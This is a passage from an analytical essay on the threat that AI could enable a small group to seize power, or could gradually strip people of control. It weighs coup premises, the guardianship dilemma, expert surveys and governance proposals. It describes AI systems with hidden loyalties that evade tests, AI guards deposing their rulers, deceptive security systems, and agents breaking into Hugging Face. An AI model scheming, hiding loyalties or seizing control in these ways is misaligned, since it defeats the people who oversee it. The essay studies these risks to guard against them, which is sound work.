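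Premise 2 is weaker than Arendt's admirers might hope, because the worst dictators of the twentieth century found plenty of people to kill for them. People's ability to refuse orders protects established democracies better, and 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen there. AI would therefore make the most difference in the countries that now seem safest, which is why Forethought stresses that even established democracies are at risk.

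Today's AI systems cannot run an army or a civil service, so premise 3 is a forecast. Forethought limits its argument to systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Nobody knows when such systems will exist, and a survey of leading AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours is not much of a guide, because the answers depended heavily on the wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but when they were asked about automating every occupation, the date they gave was 2116.

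For premise 4, Forethought describes three ways in which a few people could gain control of the systems. A head of state might openly order military AI that is loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone might also build in a secret loyalty. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Davidson and his co-authors compare such a system to a human spy, who appears to serve the public while working for someone else. A whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so the loyalty might spread to models the plotters never touched. The third way is exclusive access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model before anyone outside knows what it can do.

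Elon Musk's trouble with Grok counts against premise 4 for now, because a coup would require far more reliable obedience than a chatbot does. However, the misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues trained into a model largely stayed hidden in ordinary tests, as a secret loyalty would have to.

Premise 5 concerns the plotters' motives and their rivals. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Most people in these positions have never attempted a coup, but there are many of them, and only one would need to try. Rivals with similar AI could resist, so a plotter would probably need a large lead in AI.

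*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses how a lead might grow when one group is simply further along the same growth curve as everyone else. At a constant growth rate, a group that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But suppose that growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, so that an economy of size $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1x^2.$$

An economy of size 1 then starts out growing at 10% a year, and one of size 1.1 at 11%. On these invented figures, the leader is 22% ahead after five years, 83% ahead after eight, and 11 times as large after nine. Real economies would run short of energy and materials well before that, and rivals can copy or steal the leader's discoveries. The calculation shows only that a small lead can become large.

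A group with such a lead might not need a coup. 80,000 Hours imagines a company, Apex AI, that automates its own research in 2029 and gets three of the nine seats on a government council. It also supplies the council's advisers, data analysis and security, all of which run on its AI. By 2035 its executives could take control openly, but they see no need to, because their systems already draft most of the proposals and assess the options. The council still has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but it has lost real authority.

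80,000 Hours also concedes that taking over one government is not the same as taking over the world, since no single institution now makes all the important decisions. The plotters would still have to deal with every other country.

### Loss: institutions that need nobody

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe with no plotters. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation through a long series of sensible decisions to use AI. Their argument has six claims:

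1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both of these influences weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
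5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on lobbying against protection for workers.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive.

The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has paid for labour. People can buy coffee because someone pays them to work, and thousands of others grow, ship and brew it because they are paid too. If AI did the work, most of the money would by default go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to produce what everyone else wanted.

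States depend on their citizens in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed their taxes and military service. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and it could use AI to watch them.

The claim about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could sustain and spread would not have that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Later models from other companies could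 easily take on the same personality.

In this account, no AI system has to disobey anyone, and each company gets what it asked for. The loss of control therefore doesn't depend on misalignment in the usual sense, a gap between what a system pursues and what its operators intend. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many contributors and no single triggering event. This is the passive loss of control that Barrett and colleagues described, but across a whole society.

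People might not notice in time either, because they could be getting richer as they lose control. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than ever but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

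Claim 2 is the crux, because it is hard to tell how much of people's good treatment depends on being needed. Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, since they do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners vote and have working children who would object if the government let their parents starve. Nobody has seen a society in which almost everyone is in a pensioner's position. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the importance of dependence in general is hard to see because "we have never seen its absence".

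Governments funded by oil revenue provide a rough test of this argument. Many are autocratic, which fits the argument, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can outlast the government's dependence on its citizens that helped create them, at least for a few decades and in a country where most people still have jobs.

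Delegation alone is also not enough to support claim 6. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A society could therefore be far into the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe and still be able to reverse it.

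### One argument with two endings

Researchers who worry about coups and researchers who worry about rogue AI have often worked separately. Davidson has pointed out that their arguments are nearly the same:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop AI that surpasses them. | People develop AI that surpasses them. |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power. | A small group controls the AI. |
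| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself. | The AI seizes power for the group. |

An AI system would need the same skills to take over a country in both scenarios, which differ in whom the system obeys. Any doubt that AI could ever take over a country therefore applies to both, and anyone who finds one scenario plausible has a reason to take the other seriously.

That difference also means that reducing one danger can increase the other. If developers learn to make AI perfectly obedient, they remove the cause of an AI takeover but also supply what a human plotter needs. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the table, because nobody seizes anything, but it makes both kinds of takeover easier. Once an army, an economy and a civil service run on AI, a plotter or a misaligned system can take over more, and fewer people are in a position to object.

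### Four outcomes and the paths between them

The possible outcomes differ in whether many people or only a few hold formal authority, and in whether those who hold it can actually direct the AI systems that act for them.

| | Those in charge control the systems | Nobody controls the systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Many are in charge** | **Shared control.** Voters, courts and parliaments can correct what AI systems do, though often slowly. | **Gradual disempowerment.** Elections and markets carry on, but their results change less and less. |
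| **A few are in charge** | **Lasting seizure.** A small group directs the systems and no longer needs anyone else's consent. | **Puppet rulers.** A small group gives the orders, but its systems decide what it knows and what happens. |

Most democracies are still roughly in the first cell. A coup would move a country from there to lasting seizure, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would move it to gradual disempowerment. A country could also move from gradual disempowerment to either bottom cell, since a government that has stopped depending on its citizens is easier to capture.

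A group that uses AI to seize lasting power could end up as puppet rulers. This path gets less attention, though Hegel's lord and Horkheimer and Adorno's regressing masters suggest that it should get more. Such a group has several reasons to expect to lose control of the AI.

Coup plotters need secrecy, so they can't risk asking a large team of engineers to test their AI systems. They must trust the AI with its most dangerous task yet, with fewer checks than a company would apply to a new chatbot. After the coup, they would have good reason to dismiss the people most likely to object, who are often also the most likely to spot a fault.

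They also can't safely switch the systems off, even though the off switch would work. A day without its software left the invented benefits office with a long backlog, but a ruler whose police and soldiers are machines could be overthrown if he switched them off for a day.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives dictators a similar warning in *Nexus* (2024). He recalls the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to decide what news reached him. He also imagines a future dictator whose security system reports that the defence minister is planning a coup and asks permission to kill the minister. If the dictator believes the system, it can get rid of anyone by accusing them, but if he doesn't, he risks ignoring a real coup.

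Emperor Tiberius had Sejanus, the commander of his guard, executed in AD 31. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia had written to him about Sejanus's plot. The emperor survived because one channel of information did not pass through his guard. A dictator who relied on a single AI system for intelligence, communications and advice might have no such channel.

The dictator in Harari's example can lose control even without the system's scheming, which the example depends on and a sceptic will doubt. Suppose his security system isn't deceiving him but is wrong about plots half the time. He has no independent way to check, so he purges loyal officials along with disloyal ones, and each purge makes him depend more on the system.

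Automation would make these outcomes harder to reverse. Dictatorships have often ended when soldiers refused to fire or officials stopped carrying out orders, and neither could happen if machines did those jobs. A ruling group that still controlled its AI could choose to share power. Puppet rulers and the voters in the top right cell would have to recover control of the systems before they could make that choice.

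### The guard who might take over

Perhaps no sensible ruler would use AI to seize or keep power, given the risk to himself. Political scientists have studied a version of this problem called the guardianship dilemma, in which a guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him.

An example with invented figures shows when a ruler would accept the risk. Suppose that without a strong guard he has a 20% chance of being overthrown. With one, his enemies have only a 5% chance. But in the other 95% of cases, there is a chance $x$ that the guard itself takes over. His total risk with the guard is $0.05 + 0.95x$, so the guard is worth having if

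$$0.05 + 0.95x < 0.20,$$

which means that $x$ must be below about 16%. A ruler who thought there was a one in ten chance that his AI would turn on him would still deploy it, and by his own lights he would be right.

Rivalry raises the risk that he will tolerate. If a neighbour or a domestic opponent acquires an AI army, a ruler without one is in more danger than before. Assume that his own guard would still cut the danger from enemies to 5%:

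| Risk of overthrow without a guard | Highest acceptable chance that the guard takes over |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 60% | 58% |

A ruler in the last row would accept a guard that was more likely than not to depose him. Accepting it makes his rivals less safe, so they move down the table too.

The guard is much worse for bystanders than for the ruler. If $x$ is 15%, it lowers the ruler's total risk from 20% to just over 19%, but everyone else now faces a chance of about 14% that an AI system takes over, up from zero. Many of them would not have minded if one ruler had replaced another, and some would have welcomed it.

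The risks to bystanders also add up across rulers. Suppose ten rulers each deploy a guard with a 10% chance of turning on them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one guard takes over is about 65%. If all ten bought the same model, a takeover somewhere would be less likely, but all ten guards might turn at once.

The calculation assumes that the ruler knows $x$, but he would probably be guessing. If he guessed 10% and the true figure was 30%, he would expect a total risk of about 15% but face one of about 34%, far worse than having no guard. He might also underestimate $x$ for the same reasons any operator is slow to look for bad news.

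*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that political scientists have overstated the problem for human armies. Generals who overthrow a government must then face its enemies, so a serious outside threat tends to keep them loyal. They are more likely to turn disloyal when they and the ruler disagree about how serious the threat is, because the ruler may then misjudge how much reason they have to stay loyal. This is partly reassuring about AI, since a system that took over would also inherit the ruler's enemies. But a ruler would buy an AI guard largely because it could assess threats better than he could, so the two might well disagree about them.

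Rulers are also safer with human guards because conspiracies are hard to organize. Plotters have to recruit each other one at a time, and any of them may reveal the plot. Copies of one AI model wouldn't need to recruit each other if they all reached the same conclusion. Hundreds of agents, each a separate copy, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### How experts rate the two risks

The best recent survey puts the two dangers close together. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24.

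For each risk, they estimated the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI that pursues its own goals against people's | about 17% | 9% |
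| Dangerous capabilities, whoever or whatever misuses them | 21.5% | 12% |

The gap of about one point between the first two rows is not meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The experts expected precautions to remove nearly half of the risk from misaligned AI but only about two-fifths of the risk from power centralisation. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, which came second to weapons and cyberattacks.

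Loss of human agency is the category closest to gradual disempowerment. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% with precautions. That estimate covers only five years, while the process might take decades, so the lower figure does not show that the experts think it less serious in the long run.

These numbers are less alarming than they look. The survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths or a worldwide "authoritarian lock-in". Its category of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high rating without expecting a coup. Only 80 participants claimed expertise in that category. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes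 than good forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, about 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

The survey shows that people who study AI risk see a few people seizing power as more than a minor concern alongside rogue machines. It was done before the break-ins of 2026, and nobody has repeated it yet.

### Would people let it happen?

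Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that gradually becomes powerless with little resistance. The philosopher Petr Jedlička finds this implausible, arguing in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who see what is happening and organise against it.

History largely supports Jedlička's view. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Jedlička notes that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He expects societies to split between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

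He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social insurance, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. For disempowerment to be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, very different governments would have to fail in much the same way.

His most original point is that belief in a prediction can stop it from coming true. If enough people come to believe that AI is about to overtake them, they may act to prevent it before the technology is ready. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI begins to improve beyond human understanding.

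The best reply to Jedlička's objection is that resistance works because institutions depend on the people who resist. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers. The Luddites were defeated by soldiers whose consent the government needed, but a future government might not need soldiers' consent. The objection is therefore strongest early on, when workers still have something to withhold, and weakens as automation proceeds. Jedlička partly accepts this, saying that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt.

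A further difficulty, which he does not pursue, is that fear of revolt would make a ruler want an automated guard. In the calculation above, if unrest raised the risk of overthrow from 20% to 40%, the ruler would accept more than twice the risk of an AI takeover. Conflict might therefore prevent gradual disempowerment but leave a dictator, or the dictator's machines, in control of the society.

### Do these stories serve the people who tell them?

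Other critics object less to the details of doomsday scenarios than to the whole genre. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued that stories of all-powerful machines help technology companies attract investment and let their executives dominate the debate about regulation. Meanwhile, biased software and surveillance already harm people. Hipólito and Podosky's complaint about sensational talk is a similar objection.

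This criticism has some merit. A company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising it, and anyone who believes that only a few responsible developers can be trusted with AI has an argument for concentrating power in those few. The scenarios are also hard to test. If a scenario depends on five premises, each with an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33%, which is easy to forget when the story is vivid.

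But a claim can be useful to a company and still be correct. The objection also fits the coup argument badly, since Forethought names the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup, which is an odd thing for a company to want people to believe. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks worried more about them but no less about present harms. The experiments measured opinion, so they can't show whether talk of existential risks diverts legislators' time or funders' money, where distraction might matter more.

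### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most complete alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades, because organisations adopt technology much more slowly than researchers invent it. Factory owners had electric motors for about 40 years before they gained much from them, since they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Law and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

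This gives people time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI does more of the work, more human jobs will consist of specifying, monitoring and limiting what it does. They also question the assumption that competition always puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise had a poor safety record and lost its business, while the more careful Waymo expanded.

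They would say both catastrophic scenarios rest on confusing a system's ability with its power. A model that can plan a coup in a test has no soldiers, money or access unless people provide them. People can withhold these, and can use limits, audits and circuit breakers without having to be smarter than the machine. A simple limit of this kind would have been enough at Knight Capital.

The cases support much of this, since the operators usually had time and a remedy. But a coup requires control of only a few institutions, and slow adoption across the economy does not prevent one from starting in the two most likely places, an AI developer or an army. A developer can use its own models the day they are finished, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and an army at war has strong reasons not to wait.

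Slow change also wouldn't rule out the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it happens in small steps over many years. Each step passes a reasonable test of whether AI does the job better. It is unclear whether people whose job is to monitor AI will stay good at it, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They regard these as familiar political dangers that AI could make worse, and think people should respond to them by the usual political means. Whether those means will still work depends, like the rest of the argument, on how long governments and companies will continue to need the people they govern and employ.

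## Measures against one danger that affect the other

Making AI perfectly obedient could reduce one danger and increase the other. Other measures could do the same, because many proposals for governing AI would change both who controls a system and how well anyone controls it.

### One national project or several

Some people want the US government to merge the leading AI developers into a single project, like the wartime Manhattan Project. Competing companies may skimp on safety to keep up, whereas a single project could stop for six months without a domestic rival overtaking it. Fewer projects also means fewer chances of an accident. If each of five competing projects independently has a 3% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of them will. A single project would be safer overall even if it were four times as likely to lose control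 as each of the five.

It would also make a seizure of power easier, because no domestic rival would have similar AI to resist with. People who objected would have nowhere else to do the same work. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him.

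The gain in safety from a single national project is uncertain, even though fewer developers would be competing. The project would probably still race against China. It might also settle on one method of controlling AI before anyone had properly tried the others, much as Air Force funding made numerical control the standard for machine tools. A single project would almost certainly concentrate power further, so the case for it is weak unless competition between domestic developers is the main source of danger.

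### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model. If developers published their models' weights, no company could cut users off from a model they relied on or quietly change it. Outside researchers could also look for secret loyalties in the models, and people threatened by a plotter would have AI of their own.

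But once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. xAI froze Grok's account on X within a day of the Hitler posts, but that would not have stopped Grok if thousands of people had been running their own copies. Safeguards are also easy to remove from a published model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

Open release may also spread less power than its supporters hope. If a company can run a million copies of a model and a university can run a thousand, publishing the weights gives both the same model but leaves the company with a thousand times as much AI labour. Older models are safer to publish, but they do less to offset the advantage of whoever has the newest model.

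### Approval by several parties

Another proposal would require several independent people or organisations to approve major actions, such as retraining a frontier model or putting one in command of weapons. This would bring back some of the refusals that have stopped coups. It would also catch mistakes like the change a single xAI employee made to Grok's instructions.

Suppose five people hold keys, and each independently has a 20% chance of going along with an unlawful seizure of power. If any three can approve an action, the plot has about a 6% chance of getting enough support. If all five must agree, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

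Unanimity would be a bad rule for stopping a system, though. If each of five key-holders is independently unreachable 10% of the time, all five are available only 59% of the time. It would be better to let any one of them order a temporary halt, which the others could later overturn.

These figures hold only if the key-holders judge independently. If all five ask the same AI system for advice, whoever trained it may hold the real authority. The key-holders also need time to read what they approve, so the rule can cover only a few actions, and an agent might reach a forbidden result through many small steps that need no approval. Even so, the proposal can reduce both dangers, and it is little burden when the action is rare and not urgent.

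### AI that puts the law above its operator

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They worried about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for their operators without fear of prison. An agent that refused such orders would provide the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on a crowd. The same training might also reduce loss of control, since the agent would treat breaking into Hugging Face's computers as forbidden even if it thought the break-in would help with its task.

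An agent willing to refuse its operator is harder to direct, especially if it misreads the law. Developers could limit this danger by training it to refuse orders but never to resist correction or shutdown. But a plotter with access to the training could then remove the refusals. The proposal therefore works much better if several parties must approve changes to the training.

A second difficulty is that rulers can change the law. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, so an obedient machine would have had a legal basis for carrying out much of what followed. Even in a democracy, someone has to tell the system what the law is. Robodebt's officials had a written opinion that income averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and a system given only that opinion might have kept sending out debt notices.

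### Anthropic and the defence department

In late 2025 the US defence department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The surveillance restriction is mainly about concentrated power and the warfare restriction mainly about loss of control, though weapons that carry out any order would also help someone plotting to seize power.

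Most of the facts are undisputed and come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the department's use had always included both restrictions. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Such gaps in the law are a weakness of any rule that requires an AI system only to obey the law.

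On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told Anthropic's executives that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either treat the company as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential by forcing it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

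Anthropic's chief executive replied two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He stressed that his company had been the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it what it wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

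The department had a better claim than Anthropic to be the operator, since it ran Claude on its own systems and acted through it. But one of its officials, Emil Michael, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. The evidence did not support him. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual promises it had no technical means to enforce. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft agreement, saying "I think we are very close here."

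Anthropic did have some control before delivery, because it trained the model. Two courts reached different results, partly because they applied different laws:

| Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, 27 August | For Anthropic | The government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The department was free to choose another supplier. |
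| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September | For the department, by two judges to one | Training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, even without a bad motive. |

The reasoning in the second row comes from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The appeals court's majority worried that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when the department needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This worry is consistent with the evidence in California, because a developer can train refusals into a model before delivery and still be unable to change it afterwards.

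In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case.

Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that commanders can't be sure what a system will do if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" deciding military matters also has some merit, since voters cannot remove Amodei.

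On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that developers cannot keep their safety commitments if the department can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. MeriTalk covered their filing in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, gave a similar warning about contractors who enforce lawful restrictions in good faith.

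Three parties can therefore claim to direct the same system. The developer decides what the model tends to do, the customer gives it orders, and the state makes laws for both. In this dispute the customer was part of the state. A hospital that disliked Anthropic's terms could only have bought another model, but the government could also punish the company for them. Congress could settle much of the argument by setting limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the department whichever supplier it used and would not depend on one company's willingness to lose a customer.

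### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's safety reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). During Robodebt, the Ombudsman had to press the department for the legal advice that undermined its case. An investigator with an employee's access might have found that advice without the department's help.

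Evaluators could reduce loss of control by finding faults that the staff had missed or ignored. They could also make a secret seizure of power harder by testing models for hidden loyalties and recording who had access to unreleased ones. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* does not count as a full endorsement.

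The best objection to relying on evaluators is that they can observe but have no power to stop anything, and that they depend on the company's goodwill for continued access. METR, for example, could not publish much of its evidence about Anthropic. An evaluator who expects to be invited back may also soften a report.

A legal duty would reduce this dependence. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that it was an agreement to "self-police". A company that changes its mind can ignore the accord, but would risk a penalty for ignoring a state law. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since set out five elements that he thinks any effective AI law needs. Amodei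 also opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws such as Illinois's and California's on AI audits.

### A coordinated slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also called for developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety "has time to keep up". AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face had helped persuade him. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he thinks a somewhat more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, with an exemption from competition law. He would then seek agreements with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

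A simple calculation shows why developers might want a slowdown but not start one. Suppose a developer that races while its rival pauses gains an advantage worth $A$, and the rival loses $A$. Each developer loses $C$ if there is a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both pause, 10% if one races and 15% if both race.

- If the rival pauses, racing is worth $A - 0.1C$ and pausing is worth nothing, so pausing is better when $C$ is more than 10 times $A$.
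- If the rival races, racing is worth $-0.15C$ and pausing is worth $-A - 0.1C$, so pausing is better only when $C$ is more than 20 times $A$.

Below 10 times, both race. Above 20 times, both pause without an agreement. In between, each would pause if it were sure that the other would too, so whether they pause depends on having an agreement that they can verify. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" makes an agreement less likely, because anyone who believes it values $A$ very highly.

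Verification is the main difficulty. The New Indian Express points out that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks the same as one that is running an existing model. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, so Amodei's first step would help with his second. But it is hard to imagine China or the United States admitting the other's evaluators.

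A slowdown would probably reduce loss of control if it held. Its effect on power depends on whether developers agree to limit how fast their models improve or how capable they can become. Suppose one developer's models score 100 on some index and another's score 80. If both may improve by 10 points a year, the leader is still 20 points ahead after five years. If they agree on a ceiling of 120 instead and improve at the same rate, the leader reaches it in two years and the other catches up in four. A limit on releases alone would be worse than either, because companies would keep their best models to themselves.

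Amodei, whose own company is at or near the front of the field, proposes limits on the rate of progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and thinks Amodei already has too much power. Chinese state media went further, with the *Global Times* calling the plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei lent this charge some support by asking for tighter controls on China's access to chips in the same essay. His fear of losing control may still be a good reason for a slowdown, but it does not follow that the leading companies should write its terms.

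### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Concentration of power | Loss of control | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Raises it sharply | May lower it | The race with China would continue, with fewer methods of control on trial. |
| Published weights | Lowers it somewhat | Raises it | Most of the computing power stays with a few companies. |
| Approval by several parties | Lowers it | Lowers it for rare, major actions | The approvers may all rely on the same AI advice. |
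| AI that puts the law first | Lowers it while the law is sound | Could go either way | Rulers can change the law, and plotters can retrain the system. |
| Embedded evaluators | Lowers it | Lowers it | They depend on the company and cannot stop it. |
| Coordinated slowdown | Depends on the terms | Lowers it if developers comply | Outsiders cannot easily verify it. |

### Winner's remedy: disconnect it and see

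These proposals mostly assume that people know which systems they depend on, but Winner thought they did not. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he suggested dismantling or disconnecting parts of a technical system for a while, to learn what relied on them and whether people wanted them back. He called this epistemological Luddism, after the English machine-breakers, though it does not require destroying machines.

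Netflix engineers already do something similar with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers learn to build services that survive a failure. The American government unintentionally ran a much larger experiment when it banned Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which it could have done before the ban. The defence department allowed itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it evidently did not think it could safely stop using them immediately.

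The hypothetical benefits office could do this without switching off the whole system. If its officials spent one day a week deciding cases by hand, they would lose only a fifth of their reviewing time, and they would stay in practice and could compare their decisions with the system's.

An AI developer could similarly have one team work without agents for a week to learn whether its engineers can still diagnose a fault. The same test would help a customer find out whether it could leave its supplier. It would not reveal a hidden loyalty, because a system can be harmful even if nobody depends on it. Such tests also have to start early. A hospital can have doctors do some examinations without AI while they still have the skill, but a ruler whose army consists of machines cannot disconnect it as a test.

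### Feenberg's remedy: let the people affected change the design

Feenberg wants people to gain influence over a technology's design, and one of his examples comes from medicine. In the 1980s, American trials of AIDS drugs often gave some patients a placebo and excluded people who were taking other treatments. This made the results easier to interpret, but for many patients a trial was the only hope of treatment. Some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, or shared them with other participants, which spoiled the experiment. Activists learned the science, argued for wider access and less rigid rules, and eventually joined the committees that planned the trials. Feenberg argues that they improved the experiments as well as the patients' treatment, because people were more willing to follow rules they had helped to write.

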